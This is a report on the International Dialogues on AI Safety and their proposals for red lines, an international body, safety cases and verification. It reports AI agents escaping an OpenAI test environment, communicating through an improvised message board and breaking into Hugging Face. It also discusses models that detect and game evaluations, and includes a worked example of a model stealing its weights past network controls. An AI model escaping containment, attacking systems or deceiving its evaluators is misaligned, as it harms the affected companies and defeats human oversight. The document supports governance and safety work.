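# Proposals of the International Dialogues on AI Safety for international institutions, safety assurance and verification

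## The five meetings and the statements they produced

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists meet with governance experts to discuss the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, and each produced a short consensus statement addressed to governments and AI developers. The statements are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

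Four professors convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare cooperation against worst cases, including human extinction.

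FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, ran that first event with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has organised the series since. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, meaning that FAR.AI handled its money and legal affairs, and became independent in the second half of 2024. IDAIS's history of the first four meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the partner institutions but no donors, so the series' funding is harder to trace than its membership.

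| Meeting | Date and place | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley (also "IDAIS-Oxford") | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Global coordination on frontier AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | Enforcement of the red lines |
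| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

The Ditchley statement came out on 31 October 2023, just ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The organisers use this publication date for the meeting itself. The October dates in the table come from Tsinghua AIR.

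The range of signatories has widened. Most of the 19 signatories at Ditchley were academics, but the list also included an OECD official and a former head of the UK government's Office for AI. Several people from Chinese companies signed in Beijing, including the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. New signatories in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Shanghai list includes a director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that helps set Chinese AI standards. Western AI companies are much less represented. The only signatories on the first four lists with ties to them were Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic,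 and Dan Hendrycks, who signed as director of the Center for AI Safety and also advised xAI and Scale AI.

### What an unofficial dialogue can do

Diplomats call talks like these Track II, in which people with expertise and connections, but no mandate, explore what an agreement might look like. Negotiations between officials on behalf of their governments are Track I. IDAIS participants sign in their own names. A signature does not commit any state to a law, a budget or an inspection, or commit the signatory's employer, even if the signatory runs a company or works for a public agency. Nearly every recommendation in the statements is therefore worded as something states or developers "should" do.

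Such a dialogue can produce wording that respected experts on both sides are prepared to defend at home. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series with the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, a warning about nuclear war that led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed arms control. The comparison comes from a sympathetic source, since Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting. It also shows the limit of the format. The Pugwash scientists could suggest and explain, but governments had to negotiate and ratify every treaty.

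The "consensus" is also narrow because the meetings are by invitation, and people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic AI risk probably take it more seriously than the field at large. More than 20 people attended the Ditchley meeting, according to Tsinghua AIR, but only some of them signed the statement. Staff of the organising bodies sign as well, and five of the 31 signatories of the Venice statement are from SAIF or FAR.AI. The statements are good evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text, but weak evidence of how many of their colleagues would agree to it.

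### The five Beijing red lines

At Ditchley the signatories had asked for "clear red lines" whose crossing would mean the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but they did not say where the lines should run. The Beijing meeting supplied the content. A red line, in the sense used here, is something that no AI system may do, or be able to do, under an agreed rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

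- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system may have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies and also new systems that match or exceed the original.
- Power seeking: systems must not act in ways that "unduly" add to their own power or influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
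- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The wording of each line determines what evidence would show a breach. A model breaches the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception as soon as it is able to do these things, even if it never does them, and a developer can in principle check for that ability before release. The line on power seeking concerns the model's conduct, which is harder to rule out in advance. The weapons line depends mainly on how what a person can design with the model compares with what the same person could design without it.

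Deception has a special place in the list because examiners can learn very little from a clean test result on replication or cyberattacks if the model can reliably mislead them.

None of the five red lines is precise enough to enforce as it stands. The signatories did not define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious" numerically, and they described the list as non-exhaustive. They asked for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers. Most IDAIS proposals since Beijing concern who sets the thresholds, who has to show that a model stays below them, and how anyone else could check.

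### How the diagnosis moved

The signatories' account of the danger has changed in timing and emphasis. At Ditchley they saw a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and they thought AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They were also concerned about near-term misuse, which the text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) puts first. It warns that malicious users could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction.

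The Beijing and Venice statements both cover misuse and loss of control, but the Venice statement suggests that catastrophe could come sooner. In Beijing, the signatories wrote of catastrophe "within our lifetimes". Six months later, in Venice, they wrote that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time".

The signatories at Shanghai wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control, and they supported this with examples and case studies. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, picked out this sentence in its newsletter, *Special Edition*, as the main departure from the earlier statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI is not a detached observer, as its chief executive signed the statement. In another passage that Concordia AI quotes, the signatories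 still assigned the more serious outcome, systems that deceive people and escape control, to "advanced future AI systems". The behaviour they said they had already seen was of the kind that the fifth Beijing red line is meant to exclude.

The London meeting shifted the focus to people who use AI as a weapon. In its statement, which appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They considered some damage likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow the same pattern more slowly, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The statement mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks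 ahead" for which the trouble in cyberspace should serve as a warning.

The adversary changed as well as the timetable. The Beijing red lines set limits on AI systems, and so mainly on the companies that build them. Much of the London statement deals with threats such as a criminal group with access to a capable model, and it covers protecting hospitals and power grids, checking the identity of users and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems can now execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. By that description, some systems are at or very near the red line on cyberattacks that the Beijing group drew two years earlier, though neither this connection nor the phrase "red line" appears in the London statement.

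The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ on what is at stake. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version gives a basis for its figures, and both are probably best read as rhetoric.

### Reception by officials

Most claims about the statements' influence come from people who helped write or organise them. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name or quote any of them. The organisers also report that participants presented the Venice statement to a group of policymakers and the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials. Ya-Qin Zhang made a stronger claim after Venice. In *Scientists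 Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he called the statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, as they drew up policy. He may well be right, given his contacts, but he cited no law or regulation to compare with the text.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms that Chen Jining, the city's party secretary, received Geoffrey Hinton on 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Chen sits on the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. But the city presented the meeting as a reception for guests of the World AI Conference, which opened two days later, and Concordia AI notes that the official readouts do not specify which risks Hinton discussed with his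 hosts.

There is less evidence of the statements' influence beyond the participants. The Beijing statement drew press coverage, including the Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements. This shows that staff at an international body had read them, but not that any government acted on them.

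Parts of Chinese policy have since come to resemble the statements. The Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference includes emergency response, sharing of threat information and mutual recognition of safety tests, all of which have counterparts in the Venice statement. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned about loss of control and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI set out to collect signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate, so the memo's evidence is selective.

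The dialogues could plausibly have influenced Chinese AI governance through their signatories. MIRI lists three of them, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other states. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats the association's creation as a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier AI. But these three advised their government in several capacities, which makes it harder to isolate what the dialogues contributed.

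Ideas may also have passed from Chinese institutions to the dialogues. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers that uses red lines and early-warning indicators and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. The framework resembles the Beijing and Venice statements, but the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed warning lines and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, two months before the Venice group adopted early-warning thresholds. So far, the evidence that the dialogues and Chinese institutions share a vocabulary is stronger than the evidence that any statement led to any rule.

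### The three proposals from Venice

The Venice meeting set out to answer the question that Beijing had left open, namely how to keep AI systems from crossing the red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked the international community to consider three processes:

- Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions would have national AI safety authorities prepare together for severe AI incidents.
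- A safety assurance framework would oblige developers to show that their most capable models are safe before deploying them.
- Independent global research on safety and verification would give states the means to check what developers, and perhaps one day other states, claim about the safety of their AI.

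## Emergency preparedness and an international body

### From Ditchley to London

The call for an international body took shape over the first three IDAIS meetings and has become more modest since. At Ditchley, in the text that CHAI published, the signatories asked only for an "international coordination process for advanced AI". Nearly all the concrete duties they proposed were domestic. They said governments should register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Governments should also work together to ensure they could shut down any system that crossed a red line. The signatories did not explain how to find every copy of a publicly downloadable model.

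Five months later, in Beijing, the IDAIS signatories went much further. They called for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" and proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its domestic rules meet global standards, "as determined by an international audit". The audit would assess governments, but its result would also affect companies. In return, the same institutions were to ensure that countries share the benefits of AI broadly.

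The Venice signatories kept the penalty but moved it to a later stage, and they dropped the passage about benefits. The Shanghai signatories again asked for an international body. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, paraphrases their request without mentioning a penalty. It describes a technically capable and inclusive organisation in which national AI safety agencies would share information about risks and promote standard protocols for evaluation and verification.

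The London signatories proposed no new body. In the text on Tsinghua AIR's website, they asked the leading AI jurisdictions to build their own capacity to evaluate models and to share indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats across borders. They looked to existing organisations such as Interpol for help against malicious actors. They may have retreated from a new body more for lack of time than from a change of conviction, because states could hardly negotiate one within the year that the signatories expected to have before the threat arrived. They were stricter than their predecessors in wanting governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

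### The Venice design, step by step

The fullest version of the proposal is still the one from Venice. In it, the IDAIS signatories said that each state should have an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its jurisdiction. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of safety measures. States would commit to these measures through emergency preparedness agreements.

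Registration comes first, because an authority cannot oversee a model it does not know exists. The Venice text has no details on registration, but the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register both models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A government would then know which advanced systems exist within its borders and have some means of stopping their distribution or operation.

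Disclosure adds to the register the information that the Ditchley signatories had said developers should provide, namely risk assessments, policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave. Predictions are especially useful to a regulator, who can later compare them with what the system did. If a developer's predictions keep failing, it does not understand its own model well, regardless of its risk assessment.

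Incident reporting covers what goes wrong afterwards. The industry has few developers, so each authority would see only a handful of serious cases in its own country. Much of the value of reporting therefore comes from pooling cases across countries.

The signatories used the word "tripwire" without defining it. It usually means an observable condition, agreed in advance, that triggers a prepared response. The condition could be an early-warning threshold or an event, such as a model escaping its test environment. Agreeing beforehand is meant to avoid arguments about whether to act while a valuable training run is under way and the evidence is still ambiguous.

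The domestic authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. Over time, the international body could set standards and commit to methods of verification. States could then enforce the standards on each other through incentives and penalties, such as market access. The signatories described the body as only an initial coordination mechanism, and in the long run they wanted a further regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

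The signatories did not say which states would belong to the international body, how it would vote or who would pay for it. They did not mention military systems, which a domestic safety authority may have no right to inspect. They also left open who would decide that a tripwire has been crossed and work must halt. If the developer decides, the decision rests with the company that has the most to lose from a halt. A domestic authority would be more independent, but its government may see the company as a national asset. An international body would be the most neutral, but states are least likely to accept it. The body must also "ensure" from the beginning that states adopt the minimum measures, yet the penalties that might persuade a reluctant state arrive only later.

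### An illustration: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Applying the Venice measures to this case is only an illustration. The statements contain no thresholds or deadlines, so anyone applying them has to supply their own.

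According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so a register of products on the market would have missed it. Under the Beijing wording, which covers training runs, OpenAI would have registered the model with the American authority when training began in May or June.

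Next, before the tests of hacking ability in July, OpenAI would have told the authority that it planned to run the models with reduced safeguards and was relying on isolation from the internet to contain them. The Ditchley list would need a small extension here, because it covers predictions about behaviour in third-party evaluations and after deployment, whereas OpenAI was testing its own models in-house.

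The best tripwire would have been a model reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. That first happened on 26 May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed instances in late May. The prepared response might have been to suspend the affected runs, inform the authority, and resume only once the cause was clear. Instead, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the affected software and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July.

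A tripwire sensitive enough to trigger an earlier halt would probably also stop harmless runs, and OpenAI was training several research models at the time. The case for it is still fairly strong, because the condition is easy to observe and does not depend on anyone's judgement of what the model intends.

Incident reporting looks less reliable. The managers who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' improvised message board or grasp the significance of their communication, although a team had seen some of it in May. A legal duty to report falls on the company, but a report can contain only what the person writing it knows. Any deadline would therefore have to start when someone on staff sees the event. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state.

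The American authority would then have warned its counterparts abroad. A rule limited to cross-border harm might not have required this, because both companies are American. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so a Chinese or British authority would have had good reason to look for the same behaviour at home. An authority that held reports from both companies might also have identified the source of the attack sooner. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later.

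A contingency plan would have settled in advance who did what after 19 July. OpenAI took many of the steps such a plan might contain. It quarantined the model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), delayed other training runs and brought in outside investigators. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) also promised to keep notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used. But it set its own timetable for all of this. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

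The aftermath also shows that the Ditchley idea of terminating a system and all its copies could conflict with investigating an incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and co-wrote an independent report on the incident, wants independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, run experiments that remove parts of the data. Investigators would need a preserved copy of the original model to compare with the results, so a workable plan would have to allow for stopping a model without destroying it.

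Market access would have mattered only after July, and only if international auditors had found that American rules did not require registration or reporting and other states had then been willing to close their markets to American AI.

### Comparable bodies, proposed and real

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues sorted possible institutions by function: a commission that builds scientific consensus, an organisation that sets standards and may monitor compliance, a collaborative that spreads access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. The Venice body belongs with the standards organisation. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager co-wrote the paper and later signed the Venice statement.

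The Beijing clause on market access is even closer to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which Trager and another group of colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could withhold inputs such as advanced chips. The model comes from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each state oversees its own airlines. Trager signed the Beijing statement seven months after the paper appeared. The paper specifies what the auditors certify and what other states do about a failure, both of which IDAIS left out.

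A lesser-known convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a better model for the Venice design than the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advocates of a strong AI body often cite. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Those inspections suit enriched uranium, which is scarce and measurable, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them easily. The convention, adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, obliges states to notify the IAEA and affected countries of accidents with possible cross-border effects. It required neither inspectors nor an agreement on disarmament. However, states adopted it only after a catastrophe, and the purpose of emergency preparedness is to have the agreement in place before one.

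| Body | Function | Power over states | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice body (proposed) | Convene domestic authorities, secure minimum safety measures, later set standards | Later, penalties such as loss of market access | Unspecified |
| International AI Organization (proposed) | Certify jurisdictions | Members restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions | States that choose to join |
| IAEA | Nuclear safeguards, accident notification | Inspection, referral to the Security Council | About 180 states |
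| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Joint testing and research on measurement | None | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK and the EU, without China |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess evidence, discuss policy | None | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on innovation, access and governance | None among its announced goals | States that join the founding agreement |

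The existing AI bodies in the table cover most of the functions that Ho and colleagues listed. The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025 together with the Global Dialogue, is close to their scientific commission. China's organisation leans towards providing access to AI. None of these bodies has taken on the job the Venice signatories cared most about, which is getting states to adopt common safety measures and checking that they have done so. The network of safety institutes has the right kind of members for this job, but one of the two leading AI powers does not belong to it. The UN dialogue includes all states but cannot require them to do anything. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's brief on that dialogue, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), describes coordination across borders as still limited and uneven.

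China's organisation has advanced since Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when Concordia AI noted that it had no timeline and that even its Shanghai headquarters was tentative. A year later, the chair's statement of the World AI Conference backed an agreement establishing the organisation. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental AI body. Brookings, in its review of that summer's summits, still called the organisation "proposed" and wrote that China was continuing to develop it. The organisation could in principle take on incident reporting or contingency planning, but its three founding goals concern innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, not emergencies.

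### Rivalry, enforcement and smaller states

The most obvious objection to the Venice design is that the United States and China will not tell each other about their most capable systems, let alone their accidents. In the Hugging Face case, for example, a prompt and honest report would have revealed to a rival that OpenAI had an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability, and possibly which flaws in widely used software had not been fixed.

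Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, compared AI accidents in Euronews (2025) to nuclear accidents, which even rival governments do not want to see in each other's countries. This is a good argument for sharing warnings, because both sides benefit from receiving them early. It is a weaker argument for registration and disclosure, because a list of a country's most advanced models is useful to its competitors even when nothing has gone wrong. Under a first agreement, countries would therefore probably have to keep their own registers and share only incident reports, with technical details removed.

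In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single round in May 2024. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), argues in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that such talks cannot end strategic competition but could keep it from causing a crisis. Both governments have also given AI safety higher priority, but they frame it differently. According to CISS, the American executive order and memorandum of June 2026 treat it as part of national security. In July Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI (Fortune, 2026). An agreement on emergencies would have to be narrow enough to fit both positions.

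Enforcement is the weaker part of the design. Exclusion from a market hurts only if the market is large, and two of the largest belong to the states whose developers most need oversight. If either state stayed outside the agreement, the others would have to give up its AI products, which many of their own companies depend on. A trade penalty also doesn't reach models that are never for sale, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Trager and colleagues propose restricting inputs as well as products, which would cover internal research too, but only a few states control those inputs. Relying on promises has not worked well either. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance with the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit was patchy worldwide, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

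Smaller states have a different complaint. The London signatories gave "leading AI jurisdictions" a particular responsibility for coordination. This is reasonable when so few countries host frontier developers, but it could leave most of the world living with the consequences of accidents without a say over the tripwires. A small founding group could act faster, but it might still owe other states a right to be warned, and those states would need a reason to adopt the rules. China offers developing countries training places and access to an AI weather-warning tool, while the Venice signatories offered them mostly obligations. The Beijing text promised shared benefits, which made it the better bargain for a country without a frontier developer.

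### Who would be the domestic authority

The whole design depends on each state having an authority that can register models, demand reports and order a response, but neither leading AI power clearly has one.

The usual candidate for China is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing institutions with official backing. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 an official of China's main planning agency said publicly that the institutions had set it up "with the support of the government", the first such confirmation. The association has since promoted voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. AI Frontiers points out that DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not sign in the second round. Since the association could not get DeepSeek to sign a voluntary pledge, it is badly placed to order the company to stop a training run.

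CnAISDA could still represent China in technical talks, where its members' expertise and contacts matter more than the legal powers it lacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China has such powers. It already requires security assessments and filings from many providers of generative AI services, and could use that experience to set up a register of models. But its 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's research model.

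The American institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has a similar problem. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Brookings describes the federal approach after the June 2026 executive actions as voluntary, security-focused and "adoption-first". If a company chose to report an incident, the institute could pass the report on to partners abroad. It could not have suspended OpenAI's training runs in May, because Congress has not given it the powers to do so.

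## Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is meant to keep developers from training or releasing a dangerous system, whereas emergency preparedness limits the damage once something has gone wrong. Since 2023, the IDAIS signatories have put the burden of proof on developers, so a company that cannot show its system is safe would have to wait, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

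### From Ditchley to London

The Ditchley signatories wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the red lines. Developers would do so before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training as well. The Chinese version, which CHAI published alongside the English one, is stricter because it requires developers to prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence. Stuart Russell said of companies that fail that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The signatories also asked for independent audits of model safety and information security. Information security matters to safety because a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards the developer relied on.

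In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories named three kinds of evidence that differ greatly in strength, "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". An evaluation records what a model did in situations the testers thought of, while a quantitative guarantee bounds the probability of failure. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its premises, but a property such as "does not deceive" is hard even to state mathematically. Because of the word "or", a developer could satisfy the Beijing wording with tests alone, but the Venice group removed that option six months later.

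The Shanghai signatories repeated the demand for safety assurance, including monitoring before and after deployment. Concordia AI reports that they also called for investment in "safe-by-design" AI. Developers now mostly train a capable model and then add safeguards. A safe-by-design system would rule out certain failures from the start, so its developer would have much less to prove. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is exploring a small part of this problem, the formal verification of code written by AI agents. Proving that a program meets its specification is useful, but it does not show that the agent that wrote it is safe.

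The term "safety case" does not appear in the London statement. In the text on Tsinghua AIR's website, the signatories rely on the cyber thresholds and the "legal compact" described earlier. They wrote that delays to a release need not be permanent. A delay gives time to assess the risk and repair vulnerabilities, with vetted security teams getting access first. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall them. For biology, the signatories proposed tiers of oversight similar to laboratory biosafety levels, with early access for the authorities "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Much of the work of proving safety would thus pass from the company to the government, which would need its own evaluators. Developers would have to do less than under the Venice statement, and states could probably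 introduce this approach sooner.

### What the Venice framework requires

The IDAIS signatories in Venice began with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. For the red line on cyberattacks, the threshold might be the ability to exploit flaws in well-defended software with some human help. The gap between the threshold and the red line has to allow for the progress models make between rounds of tests. The signatories did not say how large the gap should be.

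Below the threshold, a developer has to do only limited testing, which spares most companies the expense of full assurance. Above it, the developer must submit a high-confidence safety case. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also discuss the company's incentives and accountability structures, since a team under pressure to release a system may interpret ambiguous results too favorably.

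The signatories wrote that states "should" mandate regular third-party testing and audits before deployment, with enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. They wrote only that states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment, which is a softer position than Russell's at Ditchley.

Assurance continues after release, because systems that interact with users and with each other may develop problems that nobody could have predicted from testing one model. The signatories suggested continuous automated assessment of behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on where companies and public bodies build AI into critical systems. They also wanted run-time checks, which test whether the safety case's assumptions still hold and safely shut the model down if they do not. A developer can impose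 such checks only on copies it controls, so they are little help with open-weight models.

States could write different frameworks but should work towards recognising each other's, so that a developer would not have to argue the same case in every market. Companies might then take their safety cases to the least demanding reviewer, so states would need comparable thresholds before they could safely accept each other's approvals. This is one of the jobs the Venice signatories had in mind for their international body.

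### How a safety case works

Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a group of leading AI experts urged governments in 2024 to require safety cases from AI companies, citing aviation as a precedent. The experts valued the method because it shifts the burden of demonstrating safety to developers.

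A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and the assumptions on which the whole depends. Suppose a developer wants to use a new model as a coding agent in its own data centre and must address the red line on replication. A much shortened case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- Claim: during one year of this use, the probability that the model sets up a copy of itself elsewhere without human approval is below 1 in 10,000.
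- Argument: the model would have to obtain its own weights and then get them past the network controls. The chance of the first step is at most 1 in 100. If the model succeeds, the chance of the second is at most 1 in 200. Multiplied, these give 1 in 20,000.
- Evidence: outside testers tried to get the model through each step, and engineers measured how much data could leave the network unnoticed.
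- Assumptions: the model tried its best in the tests, the network has no unknown route to the internet, and nobody gives the agent new tools during the year.

The numbers show a reviewer how much depends on each step. A model skilled enough to steal its weights may well be able to defeat the network controls too. If the chance of the second step is then 1 in 2, the total rises to 1 in 200, fifty times the limit. Without numbers, the developer could have described either situation as "two strong barriers". The main benefit of the Venice demand for a "quantitative analysis" is that reviewers can see this difference, although the result is only as accurate as the estimates used.

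A safety case's assumptions are often its weakest part. OpenAI was also relying on isolation from the internet when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The example covers only one use of the model. If the developer published the weights, anyone could copy them and the argument about barriers would no longer hold.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments a developer can make: that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The replication example relies on control. Incapability is usually easier to test, but the argument stops holding as models become more capable.

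### Why testing is not enough

The Venice signatories wrote that testing can alert people to risks but gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. This is partly because of statistical limits. If a model never fails in *n* independent tests that resemble its real use, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand such tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and a popular model may handle more requests than that in a day.

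Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. This matters for the Venice framework from the outset, because a regulator needs some upper bound on a model's abilities before it can place the model below a threshold.

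A model that recognises tests creates a worse problem. The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests resemble real use, so if the model behaves differently when it notices signs of an evaluation, more tests of the same kind will not help. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the benchmarks that companies use to measure alignment.

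A safety case requires the developer to state this assumption and defend it, though it does not remove the problem. The developer could, for example, compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in ordinary use. Even that comparison might not be enough if the model can already deceive its examiners consistently, a capability the fifth Beijing red line forbids.

### Company frameworks and the law

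Many developers now have something like the Venice thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards a developer intends to use as its models become more capable.

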